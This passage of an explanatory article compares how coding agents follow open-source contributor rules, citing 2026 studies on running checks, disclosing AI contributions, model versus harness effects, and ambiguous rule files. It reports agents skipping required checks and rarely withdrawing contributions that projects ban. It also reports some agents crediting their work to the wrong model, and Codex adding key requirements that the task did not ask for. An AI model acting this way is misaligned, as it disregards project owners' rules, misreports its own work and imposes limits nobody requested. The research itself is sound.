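| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 8% | 60% | 0% | 2 of 30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 77% | 0% | 7 of 30 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46% | 20% | 0% | 4 of 27 |

GPT-5.5 ran checks most reliably but never withdrew a banned contribution. Sonnet 4.6 ran the checks less than half as often but withdrew banned contributions more often than any other model. A project that cares most about testing would prefer GPT-5.5, but one that bans AI contributions couldn't rely on any of the models to withdraw them.

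Each percentage comes from 25 to 30 runs, so a difference of one or two runs means little. The gap between 92% and 8% is far too large to be chance, and the model is the likely cause because both agents used the Codex harness. But the gap may have little to do with obedience, because GPT-5.5 seems to run checks whether or not it is asked to. Without the rule, GPT-5.5 had run the checks in 92% of cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in 4%, so quoting the rule made almost no difference.

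GPT-5.3-Codex could also run the checks, and did so in all 27 follow-up attempts after the researchers pointed out that it had skipped them. The written rule had more effect on disclosure, raising the rate from 37% to 77% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 17% to 60% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some disclosures by GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't count because they credited the work to Claude.

### Separating the model from the harness

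In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) ran four models in each of two harnesses, so it is possible to see how much the model and the harness each affect rule-following. Their benchmark, SWE-CC, uses 823 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects, such as a 71-character limit on the first line of a commit message. When a rule applies, programs check the agent's finished work and the steps it took against it.

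The agents attempted 500 tasks in two settings. In the first, they received a link to the project's documentation and an instruction to read it. In the second, a local file contained the individual rules, and the agents had instructions to read that instead. These are the shares of applicable rules they followed:

| Model | Link, mini-SWE-agent | Link, OpenHands | File, mini-SWE-agent | File, OpenHands |
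|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8% | 55.3% | 67.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.9% | 56.3% | 65.3% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.3% | 63.8% | 67.7% | 71.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.9% | 57.2% | 56.9% | 62.4% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash came first in every column, which is the most consistent result in any of these comparisons. The order of the other models changed between columns. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna came last when it had to find the rules but was within 0.1 points of first place when it had them in a file.

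Changing the harness moved a model's score by at most 5.5 points, while models differed by as much as 10.8 points within a single harness. The choice of model mattered more in this test. However, the test didn't include Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, whose harnesses might differ more. Small gaps between scores could also come from errors in the checks, since human reviewers accepted only 87.2% of the checks they sampled.

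Kimi K2.5 gained one point from the file in mini-SWE-agent, where it opened the file in 42.6% of runs, and 5.2 points in OpenHands, where it opened the file in 91.4% of runs. Not opening the file was itself a failure to follow an instruction, but runs in which the model never received the rules don't show how well it follows rules it has received.

The scores also include much compliance that is unrelated to the written rules. Gemini 3.7 Flash retrieved text from the linked documentation in at most 1% of its runs, yet it followed more than half of the applicable rules. Many projects ask for ordinary good style, which a model can produce from its training. GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved the documentation far more often than the other models and still had the lowest score in that setting. The increase in a model's score when it is given the rules is a better measure of how much it responds to a project's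 own rules. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Luna did best, gaining 15.8 points in one harness and 12.2 in the other.

### Two reasonable readings of one file

Agents sometimes differ because the rules allow more than one reading. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode the same 278-word file. One rule was to implement exactly what each task specified. Another was that certain operations, such as payment calls, must check for a key from the caller, so that an accidentally repeated request wouldn't charge someone twice.

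The two lines clashed, which Dhuri hadn't planned. Three of the agents kept to the task. Codex applied the second line strictly and required a key in places the task hadn't mentioned. Dhuri's hidden tests never sent a key, so Codex's average score on them fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it.

Dhuri considers Codex's reading defensible, since the file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. One developer could reasonably complain that Codex ignored the instruction to do only what the task asked, while another could complain that the other three agents ignored the line about keys. The number of complaints against each agent would depend on which reading more of its users held.

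Dhuri warns against using the results as a ranking. The models differed in price, and the figures compare each agent with and without the file, "never agents with each other".

### How quickly a ranking goes out of date

New versions can change how models rank within months. When they weren't shown the rule, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 42% and GPT-5.5 in 92%. Someone comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which OpenAI model they tested. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* and the study by Dang and colleagues both date from the second half of 2026 but have no model in common. Voria and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for later versions of the agents.

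Developers can run a comparison on their own projects, with their own rules and the same harness for each model, but detecting a modest difference takes a lot of data. Suppose one model breaks a rule 10% of the time and another breaks it 15% of the time. A developer would need about 680 occasions per model when the rule applies to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, or more if violations cluster in particular sessions. If the rule applies ten times a day, collecting the data for both models would take over six months of working days. Newer models may come out in that time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, and Orchid was writing about GPT-6.1 Luna by 4 November.
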